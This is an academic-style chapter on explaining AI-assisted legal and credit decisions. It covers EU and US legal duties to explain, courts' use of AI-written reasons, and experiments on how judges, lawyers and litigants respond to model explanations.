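Developers looking for faults in their own model want an accurate explanation, but a lender that has refused a customer may prefer one that the customer cannot contest. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that post-hoc explanations of single decisions are unsuitable whenever the two sides have opposed interests.

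Their argument starts from the claim that a complicated black box has no unique true reason for a decision. Even in the detention model, whose formula we know, nothing in the formula determines how to divide the 0.30 between the pending charge and the failure to appear. A provider can therefore choose among many defensible explanations without ever lying. Besides the baseline, whose effect we saw in the detention model, it can choose:

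- **The method and its settings.** On German credit data, a typical black box has more than 100 different counterfactuals for each applicant.
- **The model.** Two models agreed on 94% of their predictions for a diabetes dataset, but their SHAP scores could differ considerably even for a person who got the same prediction from both. On the credit data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for another.

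An outside examiner would struggle to object to any of these choices. In one case, the SHAP scores of a 96% accurate classifier were hard to tell apart from those of the same classifier trained on random labels.

Bordt and colleagues add that, to check an explanation, an examiner needs to be able to query the model. But an examiner with that access can test the model directly, for instance by comparing error rates between groups on independently chosen data, which makes the provider's explanation redundant. They conclude that a society unwilling to give the provider any discretion has to forbid black boxes for that purpose. They expect interpretable models to be harder to manipulate, but know of no research that has tested this between parties with opposing interests.

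The argument about discretion is convincing, but "redundant" seems too strong. An examiner with limited time must decide what to test, and an explanation that mentions the applicant's postcode is a useful lead. An explanation that damages the provider also deserves more weight than one that helps it, much as a court takes an admission more seriously than a denial. But the examiner should not treat an explanation that mentions no improper factors as evidence that the model used none.

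### The comparison with human judges

Górski disputes, at least for consumers, our assumption so far that people affected by a decision need to know what caused it. Philosophers of science distinguish the context of discovery, meaning how someone arrived at a conclusion, from the context of justification, meaning the reasons that support it. Legal realists, who study what moves judges in practice, apply this distinction to courts. Intuition and personal bias may influence a judge's decision, while the written reasons rest on legal sources. In Górski's view, technical explanations of AI often offer the equivalent of a report on which neurons fired in the judge's brain, which nobody expects a judgment to include.

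Górski therefore proposes justifiable AI as the standard. A borrower who is refused a loan should receive the facts of the case, the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and an argument that connects them to the refusal. Without these, a list of weights is a "regulatory fiction" that satisfies the rules on paper but gives the borrower nothing to act on. A bank that relies on an outside credit score is like a court that relies on an expert. A Polish court usually follows the expert's opinion, but it cannot justify its judgment merely by saying that an expert decided.

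Górski argues from legal theory and credit scoring, but the experiment with 31 US federal judges gives the premise some support. The grounds the judges cited did not match what influenced them as a group. If we accept such judgments as adequately reasoned, it seems inconsistent to reject an AI system only because its stated reasons did not cause its output.

One reply is that a judge's reasons are open to appeal. If a higher court finds that the reasons don't support the judgment, it can overturn the judgment, whatever the judge's actual motives were. Leonelli (2026) points out in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* that a person who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation challenges only an approximation of the model, built by a different procedure. This is a strong objection to using saliency scores as reasons, but Górski agrees that they are no substitute for a justification. Justifiable AI can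 meet the objection if the lender must withdraw a refusal that it cannot justify. If the lender may instead generate another justification for the same refusal, the borrower's challenge achieves nothing. Górski suggests that language models, supported by a layer of logical rules, could draft the justifications, and a language model can produce a new argument in seconds.

Bordt and colleagues observe that we trust human experts after repeated dealings, in which they would lose their reputation if they gave a false explanation. A judge signs the judgment and will decide other cases before the same lawyers. A borrower typically deals with a lender's software once, and the software has no reputation to lose. A named official would restore some accountability by adopting the justification and answering for it, provided the official has the time and authority to disagree with the score.

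Leonelli proposes building accountability into the system instead. A language model would read the file, but the reasoning would follow a network of variables and probabilities that experts had specified beforehand. A benefit claimant could then challenge a particular link in the network. This is only a design so far, and Leonelli acknowledges that translating a file into the network's variables is an unsolved problem, so disputes about what the file shows would remain.

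The strongest reply to Górski's position is about scale. A biased judge affects one court's cases, while a hidden fault in one model can affect tens of thousands of decisions. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal showed that such a fault can be hard to see in individual cases. It can stay hidden even if every justification is true. Suppose 2,000 loan applicants have debts slightly above a lender's guideline, which permits a refusal but doesn't require one. The model refuses 800 of the 1,000 applicants with dual nationality and 200 of the 1,000 others. The lender can truthfully cite the applicant's debts and the guideline in all 1,000 refusal letters. Showing that nationality caused the difference requires evidence about the model.

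Górski accepts that engineers can use technical explanations to look for errors and bias, so the disagreement is mostly about who should receive which kind of information. A borrower who wants to argue that the refusal was wrong needs the justification, while a regulator, or a group of borrowers who suspect discrimination, needs evidence of what the model responds to.

The comparison with judges also leaves out how much easier it is to investigate causes in a model than in a person. A judge cannot forget a case and decide it again with one fact changed, so researchers had to compare different judges on versions of an artificial appeal. If nationality is among the inputs, the lender can switch it in all 2,000 files and rerun the model within minutes. We may excuse judges from reporting the causes of their decisions because they cannot do it reliably, but a lender that has the model can at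 least run this test.

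## What the law requires of an explanation

Legal duties to explain a decision come from data protection law, the EU's AI Act, American sentencing and credit law, and the much older rule that courts must give reasons. Only some of these duties require the explanation to be faithful.

### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, prohibits decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. It makes exceptions where the decision is necessary for a contract, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person can generally demand human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

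A lender refused a loan to a German woman, OQ, after the credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. When she asked for her data, SCHUFA told her her score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It pointed out that its customers, such as banks, made the lending decisions.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court had found that banks refused loans in almost all cases where the score was low. Under the reading proposed by SCHUFA, the credit agency, OQ could not have got an explanation from anyone, because the agency would have had no duty to provide one and the bank generally doesn't have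 the information.

After SCHUFA, a loan refusal signed by a bank employee still falls under Article 22 if the score in effect decides it. The judgment sets no threshold for how heavily the decision must rely on the score. An official who departs from the score in a third of cases is probably not "drawing strongly" on it. If so, the person affected has no claim under these articles.

A criminal defendant has a weaker right to an explanation than OQ. The GDPR does not cover criminal justice, where a separate directive (2016/680) applies. The directive also restricts fully automated decisions, but its right of access does not mention the logic involved. If a European court used the invented detention model, the defendant would therefore have less right to an explanation than a customer turned down by a phone company.

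### The right to an explanation in the GDPR

Lawyers long disputed whether the GDPR contains a right to an explanation, because the word "explanation" appears only in a recital, part of the law's non-binding introduction. The CJEU settled the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. The agency told her only that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". According to the Austrian court, the information she received even showed that her credit standing was very good, contrary to the result the operator had used.

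That court appointed an expert, who thought CK should receive at least her own data, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data get the same value. To let her check this, the agency would also have to list the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

The CJEU did not adopt this list. It held that a person can demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to reach the result. However complicated the system is, the explanation must be concise and intelligible, and it must let the person understand which of their data the system used. The agency cannot meet this duty by handing over a complex formula or describing every step in detail, because few people could use either to contest a decision.

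The CJEU added that a national court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell the person how far a variation in their data would have led to a different result, as a counterfactual explanation does. But giving a counterfactual does not guarantee compliance, because it may not show which data counted. A borrower who learns only that an income of £45,000 would have been enough knows that the lender used income, but not whether it also used a postcode.

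If the GDPR applied to the detention model, two sentences would meet the test: "The system used the pending charge, the earlier failure to appear and the defendant's age. If either of the first two had been absent, it would have advised release, while age raised the score but did not change the advice." Nobody can write such an explanation for a black box with hundreds of interacting inputs. Under a strict reading, the judgment therefore pushes companies to use models they can explain, although the CJEU did not draw that conclusion.

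The CJEU held that an agency that considers information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests in the individual case and decides how much the person may see. It also held that the GDPR does not allow a blanket rule like Austria's, which generally excluded access whenever it would reveal a trade secret.

The Austrian court had asked whether CK must be able to check that the explanation is true. The CJEU answered that she can check whether her data are correct, but it gave her no comparable way to check what the system did with them. In her case, the false account came to light because it contradicted the refusal. If the agency had sent an equally false account that fitted the refusal, she would probably have had no reason to doubt it.

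In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of permitted cases and allowing companies to rely on the contract exception even where a human could have made the decision. The GDPR amendments were still under negotiation in mid-2026, according to White & Case's alert *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act covers many decisions that Article 22 misses, because it also applies when a human decides on the basis of an AI system's output. Under Article 86, a person can demand an explanation from the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system, if three conditions hold:

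- The system is a high-risk one listed in Annex III of the Act.
- The decision has legal effects for the person or affects them similarly significantly.
- The person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

The deployer must then explain clearly and meaningfully the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, so the GDPR takes precedence where both cover a case.

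Annex III includes credit scoring and some tools that assess the risk of reoffending. Its entry on courts covers systems that help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a concrete set of facts, as well as similar uses in alternative dispute resolution. A European version of the Shenzhen drafting system would very likely fall under this entry. The entry does not cover purely administrative tools, such as software that anonymises judgments.

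Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026, the AI Act's general date of application. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended Article 113, which sets the dates, but postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so its date did not change. White & Case also note that the delay is limited to Chapter III. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* opens by describing the obligations for high-risk systems as postponed to December 2027 and August 2028, which wrongly suggests that Article 86 was postponed too.

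A deployer who receives a request today still has two good arguments for refusing it. The first is that no system is legally high-risk before December 2027, so Article 86 has nothing to apply to until then. The rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk is in Section 1 of Chapter III, one of the postponed sections. The counter-argument is that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which the amendment left in place.

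Second, under the amended Article 111, the Act as a whole applies to high-risk systems in use before the postponed date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Taken literally, this exempts an unchanged credit model from Article 86 indefinitely. Systems intended for public authorities, which probably include courts, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. I do not expect a borrower to win an Article 86 case against a lender until a court has resolved these points, but the GDPR right is available now.

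### Sentencing scores and credit refusals in the United States

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a COMPAS risk score even though neither they nor the defendant could see its formula. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk on all its scales, and he received six years in prison followed by five years of supervision. He argued that due process entitled him to know how the score was calculated.

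The court disagreed because Loomis could see the same report as the judge and could check the answers behind it, which came from him or from public records. But it ruled that a judge may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must state other grounds that independently support the sentence. Every report that contains a score must also carry written warnings, including that the formula is secret, that the score is based on group data, and that some studies have raised questions about whether it rates minority offenders too high.

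These warnings are the same for every defendant, so they don't explain any individual defendant's score. The independent grounds justify the decision, but a judge swayed by the score can easily cite the defendant's record and the seriousness of the offence instead, and nobody could tell. The experiment in which federal judges cited precedent but sympathy influenced their decisions suggests that this is a real possibility.

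The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, so what the law requires depends on the state. In *State v. Walls* (2017), the Kansas Court of Appeals found that withholding most of a defendant's risk assessment from him violated due process. That dispute was more about access to the assessment's questions and answers than about a secret formula. A 2019 Idaho statute goes further. It opens the data and records behind pretrial risk tools to public inspection and prevents the tools' owners from invoking trade secrets against a defendant who wants to examine them.

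American credit law is much stricter about faithfulness. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an applicant must give the specific principal reasons, either with the refusal or on request. The official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires these to be factors the lender actually considered or scored, even if the applicant cannot see how they relate to creditworthiness. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

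The commentary also accepts more than one way of choosing the principal reasons, and the differences between them are the baseline problem from the section on saliency methods. A lender may compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among applicants who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants. In an invented example, the points are:

| Factor | Applicant | Average, just passed | Average, all applicants |
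| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income | 20 | 30 | 28 |
| Years in job | 10 | 14 | 25 |

The applicant falls furthest short on income (10 points) when compared with applicants who barely passed, but on years in the job (15 points) when compared with all applicants. Both reasons are faithful and lawful. According to the commentary, listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender's choice of comparison can therefore determine which factors the applicant hears about when a model uses dozens of them.

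### Courts that leave their reasons to AI

Under Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, courts must state the grounds for their decisions clearly enough for the parties to use a right of appeal. They need not answer every argument in detail. The duty covers the factual and legal grounds rather than the judge's actual motives, so good reasons written after the decision can satisfy it.

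Judgments on AI-written reasons have therefore depended on who made the decision. In 2023 a judge in Cartagena, Colombia, asked ChatGPT about an autistic child's right to treatment without fees and included the answers in the judgment. The Colombian Constitutional Court (ruling T-323 of 2024) found no violation of due process, because the judge had reached and reasoned the decision before consulting the model. The court warned that AI must not replace a judge's own reasoning and asked for guidelines on disclosure and checking.

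An appeals court in Esquel, Argentina, reached the opposite result in October 2025. A trial judge had left in a criminal judgment a chatbot's note that a section was ready to copy and paste. The appeals court annulled the conviction, partly because it could not establish how much of the reasoning was the judge's own. The Shenzhen system, which drafts reasons after the judge's initial decision, has a good chance of passing the Colombian test. Under the Argentine approach, the judge would also need a record of what the model contributed.

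Other challenges rely on errors in the text. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), the Georgia Court of Appeals set aside a divorce order that cited nonexistent cases. One party's lawyer had drafted the order, probably with AI, and the trial judge had signed it. In *LaPaglia v. Valve* (filed in 2025), a consumer petitioned a US federal court to set aside an arbitration award, arguing that the arbitrator had left the decision to AI. The petition pointed to facts in the award that did not appear in the record. A losing party who suspects delegation usually has only the text as evidence, and a well-written text without errors would give no sign of it.

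### Which duties require faithfulness

| Duty | What needs explaining | Could a plausible but unfaithful account satisfy it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The procedure and principles actually applied | No |
| US credit refusals | The principal factors actually scored | No |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | Not about the system's role, but perhaps about the model's reasons |
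| *Loomis* | Independent grounds for the sentence | Yes |
| Courts' duty to give reasons | Grounds in fact and law | Yes, if the grounds are good in law |

Article 86 is the entry whose requirements are least certain. The lender whose model refused applicants with dual nationality four times as often as others with similar debts could send a letter truthfully stating that the model recommended refusal, that an employee followed the recommendation, and that the debts exceeded the lender's guideline. The letter would cover the system's role and arguably the main elements of the decision without mentioning nationality. The same letter would be deficient under the GDPR because nationality was among the data the model used.

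Fresz and colleagues also discuss German company law, which requires directors who rely on outside advice to check carefully that it is plausible. Directors who fail to do so may be liable for the damage. Most legal scholars extend this duty to AI recommendations, but they disagree about how a director could check a black box. Some would accept general knowledge of how such systems work, combined with regular monitoring. A convincing but unfaithful explanation would help a bad recommendation pass the check. Fresz and colleagues expect the same difficulty wherever people make decisions with AI support, including in sentencing.

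They conclude that each area of law requires different properties of an explanation, and that current methods do not fully provide them. The main shortcomings are in correctness (their term for faithfulness) and in estimates of how confident one can be in an explanation.

### Scoring methods against the AI Act

Sovrano and colleagues attempt a direct match between ten post-hoc methods and the AI Act. They gave each method marks from 1 to 5 for seven properties, and a lawyer among them determined which properties each article requires. ChatGPT drafted the first marks from the literature, and the researchers then changed all of them. A method's score for an article is

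$$S = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{p=1}^{m} \frac{\sum_{s}\lambda_s\, q_s}{\sum_{s}\lambda_s}$$

where $m$ is the number of groups of properties that the article requires, $q_s$ is the method's mark for property $s$ as a share of the maximum, and $\lambda_s$ is 1 for a mandatory property, 0.75 for a preferable one and 0.5 for a partial one. For Article 86 there are three groups:

- **Faithfulness:** no irrelevant facts, and no relevant ones missing.
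- **Robustness:** stability, and (partially) resistance to manipulation.
- **Complexity:** few facts.

Anchors, for example, has marks of 4 and 3 for faithfulness, which give a score of 0.70. Its marks of 1 for stability and 3 for resistance to manipulation give (0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) / 1.5 = 0.33, and its 5 for brevity gives 1.00. The average of the three scores is 0.68. The published ranking lists only the top three methods, but we can calculate the other methods' scores from their marks.

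| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Brevity | Article 86 score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| RuleSHAP (rules built with SHAP scores) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| CEM (smallest sets of decisive facts) | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| DiCE (varied counterfactuals) | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

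RuleSHAP shares third place with two other methods. SHAP also ranks first for the technical documentation that providers must prepare (Article 11), with 0.76, and for the instructions and oversight measures that deployers need (Articles 13 and 14), with 0.84.

Averaging marks is a poor model of a legal duty because a high mark on one mandatory property can make up for failing another. Anchors ranks second despite a mark of 1 for stability, which Sovrano and colleagues treat as mandatory. If a method had to score above the minimum on every mandatory property, Anchors, CEM, DiCE and LIME would all fail. Sovrano and colleagues varied the legal weights by up to 0.2 and the ranking did not change, but they did not test the marks or the decision to average them. They describe the scores as indicators for choosing a method, not as proof of compliance.

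SHAP's full marks for faithfulness are also too generous, since they apply only to exact values, and even those depend on the baseline. More importantly, the ranking does not apply to explanations under the GDPR. The CJEU suggested telling people how a change in their data would have altered the result, and Bilodeau and colleagues proved that SHAP scores cannot reliably show this. A lender that chose SHAP because it ranked first would still have to rerun the model on changed data to give a refused borrower that information.

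## How judges, lawyers and litigants respond to explanations

Legal duties to explain are useful only if people can act on the explanations they get. Experiments measure whether people understand a model, trust it or can catch its errors, and results on one measure often differ from results on the others. Suppose a judge reads that the invented detention model advised detention because of the pending charge and the earlier failure to appear. The judge understands the model if they can say what it would advise without the charge, and trusts it if they are willing to rely on its advice. If the prosecutor dropped the charge last week, the judge would catch the error by noticing this and departing from the advice.

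### What legal experts made of four explanations

State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025), in *The explanation dialogues*, contacted about thirty experts on EU data protection law and automated decisions. Nine completed a questionnaire, and the researchers also held six interviews of about half an hour each. The experts took the role of a bank's in-house legal adviser. The bank had refused a customer a loan using a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, which was 81.5% accurate.

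Every expert saw a global SHAP chart and two of three local explanations: a SHAP chart for the customer, two counterfactuals from the DiCE method, and a pair of rules from LORE. They saw each method applied to two refused customers whom the model had rated as high risk, one correctly and one wrongly. The table summarises their opinions.

| Explanation | Experts who saw it | Enough to contest the refusal? | Enough to check that it was lawful? |
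| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Global SHAP | 9 | No | No |
| Local SHAP | 8 | Evenly split | Mostly no |
| DiCE | 6 | Yes, by a small majority | No |
| LORE | 4 | No or undecided | Divided |

The experts found most of the explanations hard to understand, both for themselves and for an average customer. The global chart contained nothing about the customer's own case. One expert suspected it was also misleading, because it seemed to imply that moving money from a savings account to a current account would improve the chance of a loan. The LORE rules didn't show what would happen if circumstances other than the suggested one changed. Two interviewees wanted a justification as well as a description of the model, which is close to what Górski proposes.

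The experts did not agree that any of the four methods complied with the GDPR. They judged compliance mainly by whether the customer could use the explanation to exercise their rights. Counterfactuals did best on contesting the refusal, in line with the CJEU's suggestion in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, but one expert could hardly imagine a customer using them to assess the risk of discrimination. Another wrote of the local SHAP charts that customers "can contest the decision even if they do not understand the explanation". That is true, but such a customer would not know what to argue.

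The experts' answers barely differed between the correct refusal and the wrong one. This makes sense as an opinion about the law, since a bank's duty to inform shouldn't depend on whether its model was right. But the experts only gave opinions on the explanations, so the study doesn't show whether they would have noticed the error. With nine experts, and only four for LORE, the differences between methods are only suggestive.

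People's opinions of explanations are also a poor measure of their understanding. In an earlier Dutch experiment outside law, 45 people studied a fictitious system that advised diabetics to take a higher or lower dose of insulin. One group saw the rule behind each piece of advice, another saw a similar past situation, and the third saw no explanation. The group that saw rules was better at identifying the fact that decided the advice, and felt they understood the system better. But neither rules nor examples made people significantly better at predicting the system's advice in new situations, and how well people thought they understood the system had no detectable relation to how well they did.

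The same risk arose with the eight American judges who at first mistook counterfactuals for real changes to a defendant's record. The researchers might never have discovered the misunderstanding if they had asked them only whether the explanation was clear.

### Confidence and misplaced trust

Parton, D'Ovidio and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Renegotiation of Commercial Lease Contracts*, surveyed Italian judges and other lawyers about a tool that suggests how far a court should cut a commercial rent after the pandemic reduced the tenant's income. The tool learned from 557 invented cases in which a panel of 30 judges had set the reductions, and its suggestions differed from the panel's by about 11 percentage points on average.

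All 138 survey participants had a legal background, and some were students. They read one invented case with the suggested reduction, then the three facts with the highest SHAP scores, then three counterfactuals that each changed one of those facts. The judges' confidence in the suggestion rose markedly after they saw the SHAP scores, while some other groups' confidence hardly changed. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the usefulness of counterfactuals at 3.72 on average, with judges averaging 4.25 and students 3.50.

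I would not read much into the judges' enthusiasm. They gave higher marks than the other groups to everything, including the way the case was presented (4.37, against 3.62 overall), so part of their enthusiasm may have nothing to do with the explanations. Their published averages are also consistent with a group of only eight judges. Parton and colleagues don't report a comparison group that rated its confidence twice without seeing SHAP scores in between. They also don't report a test with a clearly wrong suggestion, which matters because greater confidence is an improvement only if the suggestion deserves it.

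*How do I fool you?*, a 2019 study, tests what happens when a model doesn't deserve trust. The researchers first asked law students which facts a bail model should and should not use. The students most clearly rejected race and gender, and considered earlier time in jail and failures to appear the most relevant. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the other two.

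Each of 41 students saw either the model itself or one of three sets of rules fitted to its outputs, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it:

| What the students saw | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail and failures to appear | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model itself | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| Rules with all four facts | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
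| Rules with none of the four | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Rules with only the relevant facts | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

The groups had only about ten students each, but a gap between 9.1% and 88% is very unlikely to be due to chance. The students had read a warning that the rules showed correlations, not causes. Publishing the fidelity of the rules wouldn't have helped, because the most misleading set matched the model about as often as the honest one. This was possible because other facts in the data served as proxies for race and gender.

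Six more students were able to explore different explanations of the same model, for instance by asking how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of them trusted the model. The sample is tiny, but the result gives some support to Huang and Grote's proposal to let people run their own queries.

Practice may also correct misplaced trust. *Interface Design to Support Legal Reading and Writing* (2025) cites research showing that people's trust in AI advice over repeated legal decisions depended strongly on the advice's accuracy. It also cites evidence that highlights based on attention weights can improve trust and efficiency when lawyers work with summaries. Lawyers can check a summary against the original document, but bail judges get much less feedback, because they can't learn whether a detained defendant would have returned to court if released.

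### Rejecting wrong advice

To test whether explanations help people catch errors, an experiment must include wrong advice and a comparison group that sees no explanations. The Dutch researchers did this in a second experiment with 45 other people, in which the insulin system was right only two thirds of the time. Participants first practised with feedback, so they could learn when the system went wrong. Those who saw rules or examples then followed its advice more often than those who saw no explanation, but they did not make significantly more correct decisions.

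*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a similar pattern with explanations in ordinary language. The explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. There was no sign that the explanations worked differently on right and wrong advice, so they may have just made people more willing to follow the AI. If the system is accurate, that willingness still produces better decisions on average, but it doesn't help defendants who receive wrong recommendations.

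The format of an explanation also matters, and its effect depends on the reader's experience with AI. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants made a choice, saw the AI's suggestion and could then switch. When a wrong suggestion came with a written explanation, people without AI experience switched to it 73.3% of the time. People with experience did so 36.9% of the time and switched to correct suggestions 51.1% of the time, so they could tell right suggestions from wrong ones to some extent. The experienced group switched to wrong suggestions most often, 59.0% of the time, when the explanation was a bar chart. Whether engineers find a SHAP chart helpful is therefore a poor guide to how a judge will react to a written explanation.

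The experiment closest to official decisions concerns predictive policing. Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues (2025), in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, recruited 12 retired Dutch police officers and 180 people with no police experience. Each person went through eight rounds:

1. They read investigation notes and chose an area to patrol.
2. An AI assistant suggested an area, with a written explanation, a visual one, both or none.
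3. They made a final choice.

Half of the assistant's suggestions were wrong. In neither group did any of the explanations improve any measure of whether people relied on the assistant when they should. The officers picked the right area in about four of the eight rounds, and the other group in about three. The notes pointed to the right area in five, so both groups would have done better by following the notes and ignoring the assistant.

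Officers who saw the written and visual explanations together reported more trust (61 on a scale from −100 to +100) than the other officers (41). But there were only 12 officers, about three for each of the four versions, and the larger group showed no such effect. Twelve of the participants without police experience reported that when an explanation was hard to follow, they went along with the assistant because checking it was too much work. A judge with a long list of bail hearings would be tempted to do the same.

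However, the experiment's design made errors unusually hard to catch. Mehrotra and colleagues decided in advance which suggestions counted as right and in which rounds the assistant had good information about the area. The assistant was right in two of the four rounds where it had good information and in two of the four where it had poor information, so an explanation that accurately conveyed how much it knew would not have helped anyone spot its mistakes. The result is good evidence that explanations can raise trust without improving decisions, but weaker evidence that a more revealing explanation, such as one that displayed an outdated charge, would also fail.

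### Losing parties and the wish to appeal

For someone who has just lost a case, catching an error usually means appealing. In November 2026, University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin announced an experiment in which 859 UK adults imagined receiving an unfavourable court decision made with the help of AI. Some read an explanation of how the AI worked, others read how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got no explanation. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* gives these averages on seven-point scales:

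| Measure | No explanation | With an explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional trust in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI works) or 4.33 (how it reached this result) |

These are fairly large shifts for a few lines of text, although saying one would appeal in an imaginary case is different from deciding to pay a lawyer. The researchers attribute much of the gain in trust to a feeling of respect, which accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust.

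The effect doesn't seem to depend much on what the explanation reveals about the person's own case. A general description of how the AI works can't show whether this particular ruling was right, yet it reduced the wish to appeal almost as much as an account of the result did. An unfaithful explanation that sounded equally respectful would probably have had the same effect. The ruling was imaginary, so there was no real system for the explanations to describe faithfully.

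Whether fewer appeals are a good thing depends on who stops appealing. Suppose 1,000 people lose their cases, 100 of them wrongly, and explanations lower the share who appeal from 50% to 40%. If the explanations reassure everyone equally, the courts avoid 90 appeals against correct rulings, but 10 people with a good case also give up. If the explanations instead help people recognise errors, 70 of the 100 might appeal, along with 330 of the other 900, which is also 40% overall. The average wish to appeal falls equally in both cases, so a court that measured only the average could count its own uncorrected mistakes as a success.

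According to *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, letting litigants contest a ruling both helps to correct errors and respects their dignity. An unfaithful explanation that dissuades people from appealing undermines both benefits, because it hides errors and because a losing party who feels respected only on the basis of a false account has not been treated with respect. The bail experiment suggests that this could easily happen.

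Even a faithful explanation can be a weak ground for appeal. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) argues that an explanation that conflicts with common sense shows only that the model makes errors in some similar cases. A refused borrower might learn, for example, that the model gives lower scores to people who earn slightly more. The model is then almost certainly wrong about somebody, but this borrower may still have too much debt for a loan. Since most models make some errors, an appeal body will want evidence that this refusal was an error, such as a record that lists a debt the borrower has already repaid.
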